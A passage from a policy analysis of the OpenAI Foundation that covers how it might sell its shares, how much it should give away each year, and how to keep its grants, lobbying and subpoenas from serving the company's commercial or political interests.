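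These are losses to shareholders, and the estimate leaves out whatever the town gained by keeping its employer. Part of the lost premium would also have come from the buyer's own shareholders, so society as a whole lost less than $2.7 billion. But later returns do not vindicate the decision to keep the shares. By the end of 2025 Hershey's price was roughly four times what Wrigley had offered, allowing for a share split, while the S&P 500 index of large American companies had risen almost eightfold. (That comparison leaves out dividends, and it starts near a low point for the market.)

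The OpenAI Foundation can diversify more easily than Hershey's trustees could, because it can sell shares without selling the whole company or moving any jobs. An attorney general who tried to block a share sale would have a much weaker case than Fisher had. The state would have more reason to intervene if the Foundation sold too cheaply, or sold to a buyer with ties to its own directors.

### Evidence from Danish foundation-owned companies

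Foundations control several of Denmark's largest companies. In *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, Thomsen and Rose (2004) found that foundation-owned companies on the Copenhagen Stock Exchange performed no worse than other listed companies. This is evidence against the critics' expectation that foundation ownership makes companies lazy because no owner gets rich if the business does well.

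A later paper, *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018) by Thomsen, Poulsen, Børsting and colleagues, compared foundation-owned companies with Danish companies that had other kinds of owners. The foundation-owned companies borrowed less, replaced their managers less often and survived longer. This fits the idea that foundations are patient owners, though low turnover of managers could also mean that nobody dismisses the bad ones.

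*The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2021) compares foundation-owned companies with each other, which is more useful for OpenAI. It scores 113 companies between 2003 and 2008 on the "managerial distance" between each foundation and its business, using measures such as how far the same people ran both. Companies with more distance performed better. OpenAI has nine directors who sit on both the foundation's and the company's boards, so by that measure it resembles the weaker group.

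None of these studies can prove that foundation ownership causes good results. Founders may be more likely to leave a company to a foundation if it is already strong, and companies that failed early are easy to miss. Most of the businesses also grew slowly out of their own profits, whereas OpenAI needs vast sums from outside investors. Above all, the studies only cover whether foundation ownership hurts the company. Even a company that does as well as its competitors on average can be a dangerous place for a charity to keep all its money. Shares in Novo Nordisk, the great success of Danish foundation ownership, lost almost half their value in 2025.

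The Danish evidence therefore supports keeping control, particularly with more separation between the boards, but gives little support for keeping all the shares.

### How to sell

The Foundation has several ways to turn shares into money, and it will probably need more than one.

| Method | How it works | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Tender offer | Investors, or the company, offer to buy shares from existing holders at a fixed price while the company is still private | Limited size; OpenAI's staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares this way in October 2025 |
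| Sale in the listing | The Foundation sells some of its shares alongside the company's new ones | It competes with the company for the same buyers |
| Gradual sales after the listing | A broker sells small amounts on the exchange over months or years | Slow, and the price may fall in the meantime |
| Block sale | Banks place a large holding with big investors in a day or two | Buyers usually want a discount |
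| Gifts of shares | Other charities receive shares and decide when to sell | The recipients take on the risk |

The Foundation could not sell freely immediately after a listing. Large shareholders normally sign a lock-up, promising the banks not to sell for a set period, often 180 days. After that, US securities rules limit how much anyone who controls a company can sell on the open market without a registered offering. The limit for any three months is 1% of the company's shares or its average weekly trading volume, whichever is greater. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, 1% would be $12.5 billion, so the Foundation could sell at least $50 billion a year.

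The market may take longer to absorb such amounts than the rules require. Jones reports that the company hopes to raise at least $60 billion in its listing. If the Foundation offered a quarter of a $276 billion stake at the same time, that would add another $69 billion. Laura Field and Gordon Hanka's *The Expiration of IPO Share Lockups* (2001) studied 1,948 lock-ups and found that share prices fell by an average of 1.5% more than expected when the lock-ups ended. For the Foundation that would be a paper loss of about $4 billion, which is tolerable compared with the risk of keeping everything. But the sample included no company of OpenAI's size, and the fall could be larger if buyers expected the Foundation to go on selling for years.

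If the Foundation sold $10 billion of shares without warning, many buyers would also suspect that the SSC had found something alarming in the next model. Publishing a schedule well in advance would largely prevent this, because buyers would learn nothing new from a sale they expected. The Foundation could announce before the listing that it will sell a tenth of its remaining shares every year, whatever the price. It would have sold about half after six or seven years, and about four fifths after fifteen. Directors who expect AGI much sooner than that should want a faster start, perhaps with a tender offer before the listing.

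A large sale could also endanger the Foundation's tax status, which could in turn endanger the Class N shares. Income from the reinvested money would count against the Foundation in the public support test. If it put $70 billion into ordinary funds that paid 1.5% a year, it would earn about $1 billion a year in investment income, far more than the few million dollars a year the test allows. This is the best practical reason to match early sales to grants.

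The Foundation also has to decide when to sell shares, and almost nobody on its board can safely make that decision. The nine dual directors know the company's results and plans before the public does, and trading on that knowledge is illegal. They also have a conflict of interest, because the company will want the Foundation not to sell while the company is raising money. Leaving the decision to Kolter and Christiano would avoid the conflict, but they would still have inside information, because they learn about unreleased models through the SSC.

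Securities rules give an institution a defense against a charge of insider trading if the person who made the investment decision did not have the inside information, and the institution had reasonable procedures to keep it from them. The Foundation's board could therefore set broad goals, such as how much of the company to own in ten years, and leave the timing to an outside manager who never speaks to the SSC or the company. The board should set those goals soon after the company publishes its results, when the directors have the least inside information. It should also publish any change to the goals, with reasons. If the Foundation suspends its sales shortly before the company raises money, outsiders will have good grounds to suspect that the company made the decision.

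## Setting how much to give away each year

A manager who sells the Foundation's shares can pace the sales sensibly only if the board has decided how much to give away. The directors can choose the amount, because public charities have no legal minimum payout. In 2025 the Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organizations. In March 2026 it announced plans to spend at least $1 billion within a year. By December it had reportedly approved $1 billion in commitments and paid out hundreds of millions.

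### Pledged, approved and paid

Pledges, approvals and payments measure different things. A pledge is a public statement of what a charity intends to spend. An approval is a decision to fund a particular recipient, often over several years. A payment is money the recipient can use. If the Foundation approved a five-year grant of $300 million in November 2026 and paid the first of five equal instalments that year, it would add $300 million to its 2026 approvals but only $60 million to its 2026 payments.

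The largest figure is the $25 billion that OpenAI pledged in October 2025 for health and AI resilience. The pledge had no time frame, according to Beaty (2026) in *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*. OpenAI declined to give The Chronicle of Philanthropy a timeline.

Taylor (2026), in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, wrote on 24 March that the Foundation "expects to invest at least $1 billion" over the next year. This includes early spending toward the $25 billion pledge, so adding the two figures would count that money twice. The $1 billion also covers jobs and community programmes, which are outside the pledge.

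The best evidence of progress since then is *OpenAI基金会据悉持有价值1670亿美元股份 跻身全美最大慈善机构之列* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 东方财富网. It said the Foundation had approved $1 billion over the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars. The Foundation met its target almost four months early if "invest" means approve, but if it means pay, the Foundation may still have to pay out most of the money by late March 2027.

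The Foundation's next tax return may not show how much it paid out for charity that year. Under ordinary accounting rules, a charity records an unconditional grant in full when it promises the money, even if it will pay over five years. Private foundations must also report the charitable spending they actually paid during the year, in a separate column of their return. The return for public charities has no such column, so the Foundation would have to publish the figure voluntarily.

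### Why 2025 is a poor base year

Dividing $41 million by $167 billion gives a payout rate of about 0.02%. This low rate means little, because the Foundation received the shares on 28 October and made its first full-time hires the following March. Its grants also came to nearly three times the money it had on hand in January.

Almost all of the year's giving came from one round. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) reported grants to 208 community organizations, an average of about $195,000 each. Don Howard of the James Irvine Foundation told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that this was "an embarrassingly small amount" given OpenAI's resources. It was small, but the Foundation could hardly have distributed billions carefully five weeks after the restructuring.

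Going from $41 million to $1 billion is a 24-fold increase, but from such a low base almost any serious effort would have looked like rapid growth. The community grants are a better guide to the Foundation's routine giving because the programme has now run twice. Inside Philanthropy (2026) reports that the first fund paid its remaining $9.5 million in June 2026, and OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced another $50 million for 163 organizations in October. This part of the budget has therefore stayed the same size while the Foundation's wealth has roughly doubled.

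### What different payout rates would release

Five percent of $167 billion is $8.35 billion. The planned $1 billion is 0.6%. At $1 billion a year, the $25 billion pledge would take 25 years to fulfil, or longer if some of that money goes to programmes the pledge doesn't cover. At $8.35 billion a year, it would take about three years.

The Foundation probably can't turn its warrant into cash for years, so to raise $8.35 billion in the first year it would have to sell about 6% of its ordinary shares.

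Over a longer period the result depends on the share price. Let V be the value of the stake today, g its yearly growth, and p the fraction of the stake that the Foundation sells and gives away at the end of each year. After T years, the value of what remains is:

V(1 + g)^T(1 − p)^T

With no growth and a 5% annual payout, the Foundation's $167 billion would fall to about $100 billion after ten years (167 × 0.95^10), and it would have given away the other $67 billion. If growth varies, g has a different value each year. For example, a year in which the price halves multiplies the stake by 0.5.

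The table compares three policies over ten years. It treats the whole $167 billion as if the Foundation could sell it, and ignores inflation.

| Share price | Give 5% a year | Give 15% a year | Give $1 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No growth | $67 billion given, $100 billion left | $134 billion given, $33 billion left | $10 billion given, $157 billion left |
| Grows 10% a year | $113 billion given, $259 billion left | $207 billion given, $85 billion left | $10 billion given, $417 billion left |
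| Halves in year three, otherwise flat | $42 billion given, $50 billion left | $90 billion given, $16 billion left | $10 billion given, $75 billion left |

If its shares grow by more than about 5.3% a year, the Foundation can pay out 5% annually and still get richer. With 10% growth, it would give away $113 billion in a decade and end up with one and a half times what it started with.

With a fixed 5% payout, the halving would cut grants from $7.9 billion in the second year to $3.8 billion in the third, and organizations that had hired people for long projects would have to lay some of them off. Averaging the value of the shares over several years would soften such a cut.

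A fixed $1 billion a year protects grantees in all three cases, but only because it is so small. Even after the crash, the Foundation would have enough left to give that amount for another 75 years.

### How the 5% rule works in practice

Critics usually compare the Foundation with a private foundation by taking 5% of its latest value. Not For Private Gain, for example, valued the Foundation's stake at roughly $200 billion and compares the planned $1 billion, less than 1% of that, with the 5% a private foundation would owe. This is a fair rough guide, but the actual rule is slower and more lenient.

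A private foundation must pay out about 5% of the average value of its investments over the year, less the tax on its investment income, by the end of the following year. To calculate the average, it uses monthly prices for listed shares. It may value unlisted shares once a year on any date it chooses, as long as it uses the same date each year. It leaves out offices and other assets that it uses directly for charity, and counts an asset held for part of the year in proportion to the number of days it held it.

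Suppose this rule had applied to the Foundation since the restructuring, and its stake counted as a new asset. The Foundation held $167 billion for 65 days of 2025, which averages about $29.7 billion over the year. Five percent of that is roughly $1.5 billion, due by the end of 2026. The Foundation's approvals would have come fairly close to that, but its payments would probably have fallen well short.

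The bill for 2026 would be much larger and would fall due at the end of 2027, so that year will be the real test of the Foundation's pace of giving. The amount would also depend heavily on the valuation date. The Foundation's ordinary shares were worth about $190 billion at the summer price and about $276 billion at the price reported in November, so it could owe $9.5 billion or $13.8 billion.

Besides grants, a private foundation can count the salaries of its grant staff and other reasonable costs of its charitable work, but not the cost of managing its investments. A foundation that spends 4.3% of its assets on grants and 0.7% on running its programmes has met the 5% requirement. Low-interest loans to charitable projects also count, but when borrowers repay, the foundation must add that money to the amount it has to spend. With the tax authority's approval, it can also count money it sets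 aside for a project of up to five years. If it spends more than required, it can use the excess to reduce the amount it must spend over the next five years.

A foundation whose assets are hard to sell gets only modest relief from the payout requirement. If it can show that a block of shares is too large to sell at the market price within a reasonable time, it can reduce the value it assigns them by up to 10%, which would cut the OpenAI Foundation's required payout by the same proportion. A foundation can also give away the shares themselves and count them at market value. Congress wrote the payout rule partly for foundations with large holdings in a family company, so it had little reason to accept difficulty selling as an excuse.

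The OpenAI Foundation might have argued that its shares were not an investment, because it holds them to keep AI development faithful to its mission. That argument is stronger for the Class N shares than for the ordinary ones.

### When a minimum becomes a maximum

A minimum payout can lead foundations to give less than they otherwise would. In *The Foundation Payout Puzzle* (2001), Akash Deep and Peter Frumkin studied data on about 290 American foundations from 1972 to 1996 and concluded that managers had come to treat the legal minimum as a maximum. The foundations paid out just under 5% of their assets a year on average, while their investments returned about 7.6%.

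Foundations have different causes and investments, and emergencies arise only in some years, so there are many reasons for payout rates to vary. If each board were choosing the best rate for its own purpose, the average would be unlikely to be so close to the figure in the tax code.

Still, the study can't show what the same foundations would have paid without the rule. Some of them might have paid 2%. Five percent is also roughly what a well-invested endowment can spend each year while keeping up with inflation, so a board that wanted its foundation to last forever might choose it anyway. And some foundations don't treat 5% as a ceiling. Foundation Source, which administers mostly small foundations, has regularly reported average payouts above 7% among its clients. But many of these clients have living donors who can add money, so they are a poor guide to a foundation with one huge endowment.

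Large foundations can give away more than 5% a year. In 2020 the Ford Foundation issued $1 billion in bonds to raise its payout to about 10% for two years during the pandemic without selling investments in an unstable market. The OpenAI Foundation could borrow too, but it would then have to pay fixed debts from a single volatile asset.

The Foundation should be careful about adopting 5% as its target. Giving away 5% a year would be a great improvement on 0.6%, but that rate suits institutions that expect to be doing similar work a century from now. A charity that thinks AGI may arrive within a few years has no obvious reason to copy them.

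### Giving now or later

Much of the case for giving quickly comes from the Foundation's own leaders. Taylor wrote of getting resources to the charity before AGI arrives, and Altman expects an internal AGI by the end of 2026. Some grants are useful only before AGI arrives. Research on how to test a dangerous model, for example, is worth much less after someone has released it.

As a rough example, suppose directors think there is a 50% chance that AGI will arrive within five years, and that grants for AI resilience will be useless afterward. If they hold $1 billion in shares for five years and the price grows by 10% a year, they will have $1.61 billion, but only a 50% chance of being able to use it well. That is worth about $0.8 billion on average, so they would do better to give the $1 billion now. The shares would have to grow by about 15% a year to justify waiting.

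Even 15% growth would probably not be enough to justify waiting. The shares are likely to rise most if OpenAI builds AGI soon, when the money would come too late. If AGI takes longer, the Foundation will still have time to use its money, but the shares may have done badly because investors had bought them expecting faster progress. The average growth rate therefore overstates what the Foundation would gain by waiting in the cases where these grants could still help.

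The case for spending quickly is weaker for health research than for AI resilience. If AI makes drug discovery much cheaper, a dollar may buy more of it in 2032 than in 2027, and people will presumably still get ill after AGI arrives. Waiting would not help patients who die in the meantime, but a director could reasonably spend the AI resilience money quickly and spread the health money over a longer period.

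There is also a practical case for patience. The OpenAI Foundation lacks an executive director, and in August it was still advertising for a head of grant operations to build systems for "grants at a new scale in philanthropy". Its approval of $1 billion in eight months is already fast compared with the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, which took more than a decade to direct its first $4 billion and did not exceed $1 billion in a year until 2025.

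The Gates Foundation has more than 2,000 employees and plans to spend about $9 billion in 2026, or roughly $4 million per employee. At that ratio, the OpenAI Foundation would need around 2,000 people to spend $8.35 billion a year. But MacKenzie Scott, the novelist and former wife of Amazon's founder, gave away about $7 billion in 2025 with a very small team. She makes large gifts to existing organizations and mostly lets them decide how to use the money. This method suits food banks and universities better than new fields such as AI safety testing, where few organizations could absorb $100 million. Her giving does show that having few staff limits the kinds of grants a donor can make more than the total amount the donor can give.

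Unsold stock is a weaker excuse for limiting the Foundation's giving. Webrazzi's *OpenAI, çalışanların elindeki 7 milyar dolarlık hisseyi satın aldı* (2026) reports that current and former employees sold $7 billion of their shares in August, at a price that valued the company at $852 billion. The sale was seven times the Foundation's planned giving for the year. If employees could sell that much while the company was still private, the Foundation, which controls the company, could presumably have arranged to sell some shares too.

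The best argument for waiting is the rise in the share price. The Foundation's ordinary shares nearly doubled in value between the end of 2025 and November 2026, a paper gain more than 130 times as large as the $1 billion it approved. If it had sold $7 billion of shares in January, it would have missed a gain of about $7 billion on them. In hindsight, directors who waited were right. But directors can make the same argument after every good year, and after a bad year they can say that prices are too low to sell. A board that accepts these arguments every time will never give much away.

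The dual directors' conflict of interest over share sales also makes such arguments easier for them to accept. The practical difficulties justify a slow first year, but not the lack of a public schedule for later years.

### The Gates Foundation's closing date

In May 2025 Bill Gates announced that the Gates Foundation would spend more than $200 billion over the next twenty years and close on 31 December 2045. The foundation had given away about $100 billion in its first twenty-five years and had planned to continue for two decades after its founders' deaths. Gates said he would give it almost all of his remaining fortune. He argued there were too many urgent problems to hold on to money that could help people now.

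If the OpenAI Foundation plans to close by a set date, it matters whether it gives away a percentage of its remaining assets each year or of its original $167 billion. Suppose its shares never grow in value. Giving away 5% of what remains each year would leave about $60 billion after twenty years. Giving away 5% of the original amount, or $8.35 billion a year, would spend everything in that time. Closing in ten years would require $16.7 billion a year, about twice the Gates Foundation's budget.

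The date also keeps a board from postponing spending forever, because each year of low spending leaves more to give away in less time. This discipline is useful, but it risks careless spending near the end.

The OpenAI Foundation can't copy the Gates Foundation completely, because it has a company to supervise. If it spent everything and dissolved, somebody else would have to take the Class N shares. But it could set a date for spending its grant money and continue afterward as a much smaller charity that only oversees the company. It would need to keep enough to pay its own lawyers and technical staff, perhaps tens of millions of dollars a year, which is a trivial part of its wealth.

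Gates also had an easier choice in one respect, because the Gates Foundation's endowment is spread over many investments and its planners can estimate roughly what they will have in 2040. The OpenAI Foundation might have $30 billion or $1 trillion by then. If it sets a closing date, it should also set a rule for what to do if the shares rise sharply, such as giving away a fixed part of every large gain sooner than planned.

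### A payout policy the board could adopt

A reasonable policy would start with a low payout rate and raise it on dates announced in advance. The Foundation could pay out at least 1% in 2027, 3% in 2028 and 5% in 2029, and then 8% a year until a stated closing date. It would apply these rates to the average value of its ordinary shares and other investments at the last three year-ends, excluding the warrant until it pays something.

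Averaging makes the payout rise and fall more slowly than the value of the shares. If the shares were worth $140 billion, $276 billion and $276 billion at the last three year-ends, the average would be about $231 billion and a 5% payout would be $11.5 billion, compared with $13.8 billion based on the latest price alone. If the shares had instead halved to $138 billion by the third year-end, the average would be $185 billion and the payout $9.2 billion, compared with $6.9 billion based on the latest price alone.

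The board should count toward each year's minimum only cash or shares that have reached an independent organization, plus running costs up to a limit of perhaps a tenth of the total. It should also set dates for spending the $25 billion. Spending it by the end of 2031 would take about $5 billion a year, less than the general policy would require from 2028 if the shares kept their value. The board should add any shortfall to the next two years' minimum, so that being cautious one year delays grants without cancelling them.

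Even a good policy leaves room for evasion, and most of the methods are familiar from private foundations.

| What the policy requires | Signs that the board is evading it |
|---|---|
| Count money when it reaches an independent recipient | Announcements quote pledges or approvals and leave out payments; large sums sit in donor-advised funds or in new charities that the Foundation controls |
| Use the average value of all shares except the warrant | The board reclassifies ordinary shares as "held for control", or changes the valuation date after a price rise |
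| Raise the rate on schedule | The board postpones an increase while the company is raising money or preparing to list |
| Make up a shortfall within two years | The board writes off old shortfalls when it adopts a new strategy |
| Limit running costs | Consultants, events and salaries grow faster than grants |
| Treat the rate as a minimum | Payments land just above the required figure every year, whatever the needs or opportunities |

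Some delays will be justified. If the share price fell by 60% in a month, selling to meet a schedule might be a mistake, and if a promising project collapsed, it would be better to pay late than to fund a poor substitute. The policy should let directors who sit only on the Foundation's board approve a delay of up to a year, and require them to publish the reason and the amount delayed immediately. As a first step, the Foundation could publish by the end of March 2027 how much of its first $1 billion it had actually paid.

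## Making grants that do not serve the company

The Foundation could meet a generous payout target and still spend much of the money in ways that help the company. A grant can create customers, pay for something the company would otherwise have bought, win politicians' goodwill, or make a critic or evaluator afraid to offend its funder. All of this can happen without bad intentions. Grant staff who sincerely want charities to use AI will also increase demand for it, and ChatGPT is one of the most widely used AI products in the world.

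The Foundation owns roughly 22% of the company, so most of any gain to the company goes to other shareholders. Suppose the Foundation spends $10 million on a training programme that the company had planned to pay for. The company saves $10 million, and the Foundation recovers about $2.2 million of that through its stake. Microsoft, employees and other investors gain the remaining $7.8 million at the charity's expense.

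### What the law forbids

Private benefit is gain to a private party that is more than incidental to a charitable purpose. The IRS treats the gain as incidental when both the charity cannot help the public without also helping the private party and the private gain is small compared with the public one.

In 1970, the IRS ruled that a group that cleaned a lake open to the public qualified as a charity. The work benefited the owners of lakefront houses, but nobody could have cleaned the lake without helping them. In *American Campaign Academy v. Commissioner* (1989), the Tax Court denied charitable status to a school that trained campaign workers. Teaching is normally a charitable purpose, but almost all of the graduates whose jobs were known had gone to work for Republicans, and the court found that the school benefited the Republican Party too much.

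A grant that lets a hospital buy whichever AI software works best resembles the lake, while one that requires the hospital to use ChatGPT looks more like the academy. Most grants fall somewhere in between, and the law offers little help in judging them. The special taxes on excess benefits apply only when a charity's insiders gain. Otherwise the main federal penalty is loss of tax-exempt status, which the IRS seldom imposes because it is so severe. The two attorneys general could also sue the directors for misusing charitable money.

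The limits on lobbying are more precise. A public charity that chooses the fixed dollar limit may spend at most $1 million a year on lobbying, however large it is, and only $250,000 of that on urging the public to contact legislators. The $1 million limit is 0.1% of the budget of a charity planning to spend $1 billion. But it covers only attempts to influence legislation, so nonpartisan research and comments to regulators do not count. Unrestricted grants to other charities that lobby generally do not count either, so the Foundation could support fifty policy groups this way without using any of its allowance.

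### Customers and the People-First AI Fund

The Foundation's best-documented programme is the People-First AI Fund, which supports American community organizations. OpenAI took applications between 8 September and 8 October 2025, using a form with four short questions, and nearly 3,000 organizations applied. Outside grant experts and members of an advisory commission helped staff review every application. The fund gave a total of $40.5 million to 208 organizations, about 7% of the applicants.

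These grants were unrestricted, so a food bank could spend the money on rent and never buy any AI. For the second round, the OpenAI Foundation's *Committing to communities* (2026) promises that the fund is "platform-agnostic", meaning that an applicant's choice of AI tools will not affect its chances. The possible sales are also too small to justify the grants as marketing. If each of the 208 organizations bought 25 ChatGPT subscriptions at $20 a month, the company would take in about $1.25 million a year, or 3% of what the Foundation gave away.

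The fund probably does more for the company by encouraging the idea that a good charity uses AI. Applicants in 2026 had to show a genuine interest in exploring AI. A legal aid office that wanted more lawyers and fewer chatbots would have had to hide that view or present it as an interest in how communities shape the technology. The Foundation could fix this by accepting applicants who want to study whether AI is useful to them.

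The board directed the fund's other $9.5 million to larger projects. According to the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026), five of the six recipients work in health. For example, Dollar For helps poor patients get hospital bills forgiven, and Every Cure looks for new uses for approved drugs. Their use of AI is no reason to reject such projects. The risk is that grant money returns to the company as revenue, as it would if a hospital spent $4 million of a $10 million grant on OpenAI's models. Recipients should choose their own suppliers, and the Foundation should publish how much of its grant money they pay to the company.

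The sixth recipient, the Lenfest Institute for Journalism, is training local reporters to use AI tools, with Axios as a partner. OpenAI already had a commercial partnership with Axios and had paid for some of its expansion into new cities. Even if the training is excellent, this grant needed more careful screening than one to a food bank, because the reporters may both use the company's products and report on the company.

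The company, rather than the Foundation, should fund projects with obvious commercial value. In *Teachers union partners with Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI*, CBS News reported that OpenAI had committed $10 million over five years to an academy that trains teachers to use AI. The academy could create a great many customers, and OpenAI made the commitment as a business, alongside two competitors.

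### RAISE US and the company's bills

In June 2026 Gina Raimondo, a former US commerce secretary, and Eric Holcomb, a former governor of Indiana, launched RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026) reports that the nonprofit hoped to raise $1 billion over several years and already had more than half. It plans to test ideas such as wage insurance, which covers part of the lost pay when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. Its anchor partners from the technology industry were Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation.

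Not For Private Gain noticed that the first three appeared to be paying from their businesses, while OpenAI's contribution came from its charity. The group argues that if the Foundation pays for things the company could and would have paid for, it is not fully carrying out its mission and is acting like "an ordinary PR or government affairs arm".

The grant can reasonably be defended. The Rockefeller Foundation and several other charities also support RAISE US, and helping people through economic change is part of what the Foundation said it would do. The Foundation may also have given more than the company would have. But three comparable businesses contributed their own money, which is good evidence that the company would have contributed something. The legal case against the grant is weaker than the ethical one, because there is no sign that the company had promised money and then let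 the Foundation pay it.

The company also got much of the credit. Altman, appearing as the company's chief executive, gave the statement of support for the launch and spoke of the Foundation's pride in the project. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big companies aim to ease AI transition for American workers* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times, then listed OpenAI among the "AI labs preparing to go public" that had funded the group, so few readers would have guessed that the money came from a charity.

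RAISE US promises that no corporate contributions will fund its Policy Lab, which will recommend new laws and incentives. That promise might not exclude the Foundation's money, because the Foundation is legally a charity despite the dual directors on its board. This matters because Fortune (2026) reports that RAISE US is exploring changes to corporate taxes. RAISE US should treat the Foundation's money as corporate when it applies the promise.

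For similar future projects, the Foundation could check how much competing companies are paying. If Anthropic gives $20 million from its own funds, OpenAI should give a comparable amount from its own before the Foundation adds anything. This rule would sometimes delay a good project, and the company could evade it by giving a token sum early. But it would at least make the company show how much it was willing to pay.

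### Goodwill, critics and subpoenas

RAISE US works mainly through state governors, starting with those of Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah. It has also announced a $1 million partnership with the National Governors Association to develop state AI policy (*NGA, RAISE US Announce $1 Million Partnership*). Governors sign or veto AI laws, so their goodwill is valuable to an AI company. The projects may still be worth funding, but the Foundation should not help choose the states or the policies.

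The timing of the People-First AI Fund raises a similar problem. OpenAI's *A People-First AI Fund* announced the $50 million in July 2025, while the attorneys general of California and Delaware were still deciding whether to object to the restructuring. Nonprofits were among the loudest opponents of it. Applications closed 20 days before the restructuring was complete, so thousands of charities were hoping for money from OpenAI in the weeks when their criticism could have mattered most.

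OpenAI says it made the fund because its advisory commission recommended it after listening to communities around the country. The commission did recommend it, but this does not rule out a political motive. Catherine Bracy of TechEquity, one of the critics, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that however much the Foundation spent, it was "a glorified corporate social responsibility program".

The best evidence that the fund did not buy silence is its $450,000 grant to PICO California, a network of faith and community groups. PICO belonged to Eyes on OpenAI, the coalition that had campaigned over the restructuring. PICO's director said the grant came with no limits on advocacy beyond the usual tax rules, and that the group would stay active in the coalition. The grant shows that criticism did not disqualify an applicant, but one case doesn't show how the other 207 recipients behaved or what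 unsuccessful applicants decided not to say.

As part of its defense against Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI sent some of its critics subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony. By October 2025, at least seven nonprofits that had criticized OpenAI had received one, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) describes two that arrived in early August, one for the advocacy group Encode and one for its general counsel, Nathan Calvin.

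The Verge's report *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* names other subpoena recipients, including the San Francisco Foundation, the Future of Life Institute and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. In many of the subpoenas, OpenAI asked whether Musk had funded or worked with the group. It also sought the names of everyone who had ever given the group money, and all the group's documents about OpenAI's restructuring. Staff of Encode and Legal Advocates write Not For Private Gain's reviews, so the reviewers have their own grievance against OpenAI.

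Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the subpoenas were meant to uncover conflicts of interest and ties to competitors. According to The Decoder, he also pointed out that Encode had sided with Musk early on. OpenAI could reasonably ask whether a rival who was suing it had paid for a campaign against it. But a demand for the name of every donor a group has ever had goes well beyond that question, and is expensive for a small charity to answer. Even Robert Ross, who had served on OpenAI's own advisory commission, called the subpoenas "distressing".

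The subpoenas probably did more to discourage criticism than the grants did. A charity thinking of speaking out in September 2025 could see that OpenAI was offering money to some nonprofits and subpoenaing others. The Foundation was a defendant in Musk's case, so its directors can't dismiss the subpoenas as purely the company's affair. They could require any OpenAI entity to get approval from a director who sits only on the Foundation's board before subpoenaing a nonprofit critic. This rule would slow OpenAI's lawyers, and it would be useless if "critic" were defined too narrowly.

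### What studies of corporate giving have found

The strongest research on whether companies use charity to gain influence covers the foundations of large American corporations. In *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (2020), the economists Bertrand, Bombardini, Fisman and Trebbi studied what happened when a member of Congress joined a committee that mattered to a company. Joining a committee doesn't change the needs of the member's district, so a rise in the company's giving there suggests a political motive.

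They found such a rise, and giving also fell for a while after a member left Congress. It followed much the same pattern as the companies' openly political donations. A nonprofit with a politician on its board was more than four times as likely to receive a grant. The economists estimated that 6.3% of corporate charitable giving may be politically motivated, which was about two and a half times what companies gave through their political action committees and 35% of what they spent on federal lobbying. The study is good evidence that companies expect gifts to buy influence, but weaker evidence that the gifts succeed, since it doesn't measure whether legislators changed their votes.

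A second study, *Hall of Mirrors* (2021), by the same four economists and Hackinen, gives more direct evidence of the effects. It matched corporate foundations' grants with comments that companies and nonprofits sent to federal agencies about proposed rules between 2003 and 2016. Shortly after a company gave to a nonprofit, the nonprofit became more likely to comment on the same rules as the company. Its comments also resembled the company's more than other nonprofits' comments did. When a company's recent grantees had also commented, the agency's discussion of its final rule was closer to the company's comments.

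Company grants can mislead officials even if they don't change any nonprofit's mind. Companies may have chosen nonprofits that were about to agree with them anyway, but an official who reads the same argument from a manufacturer and a patients' group it funds will still wrongly think that two independent parties agree.

Those corporate foundations usually depend on their company for money and staff, whereas the OpenAI Foundation controls its company and already owns shares in it. The company's managers can't punish the Foundation by cancelling next year's donation. It would therefore be wrong to apply the 6.3% estimate to the Foundation's $1 billion and conclude that it will spend $63 million on politics.

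The motive still applies to the OpenAI Foundation, though, because a law that hurts the company also reduces the Foundation's wealth. An ordinary corporate foundation has far less of its own money at stake. Grantees probably behave the same way too. A policy group that hopes for a second grant will think about what its funder wants, and knowing that the charity legally controls the company, rather than the reverse, won't reassure it much.

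### Grants to safety researchers and policy groups

OpenAI also funds outside researchers under its own name, without describing the money as the Foundation's.

| Programme | Amount | Who chooses the recipients | Possible conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Alignment Project | $7.5 million | UK AI Security Institute | The institute also tests OpenAI's models |
| Research on AI and mental health | Up to $2 million | OpenAI | Recipients study harm that ChatGPT may cause |
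| Policy ideas | $1 million, plus up to $1 million in credits for OpenAI's models | OpenAI | Recipients advise governments on taxing and regulating AI |
| The Foundation's AI resilience programme | More than $130 million planned by June 2026 | The Foundation | A co-founder of OpenAI runs it |

The Alignment Project has the best design of the four. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* promises that the gift will not influence how the project selects research, and Renaissance Philanthropy helps administer it. The UK AI Security Institute puts OpenAI's share at £5.6 million of £27 million, or about a fifth. The project could continue without OpenAI's money, although the institute's staff would still notice the loss.

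The mental health programme is more open to criticism. OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025) describes more than 1,000 applications, which OpenAI's own experts reviewed. Critics called what appears to be the same programme "grantwashing", arguing that small grants could compromise researchers while leaving the largest dangers unstudied. An outside review panel would have addressed much of this complaint at little cost.

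The policy programme is small, averaging about $71,000 in cash for each of its 14 projects. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) invites recipients to challenge the company's own proposals. One recipient, the Tax Foundation, will study how to tax an economy that uses more AI. Another grant goes to a commission on AI and work, which Raimondo co-chairs and Google also funds. Harry Holzer, a member of the commission, had already told The New York Times that its members would not hesitate to discuss a tax on excess profits. That is encouraging, but the commission's final report will show whether they do.

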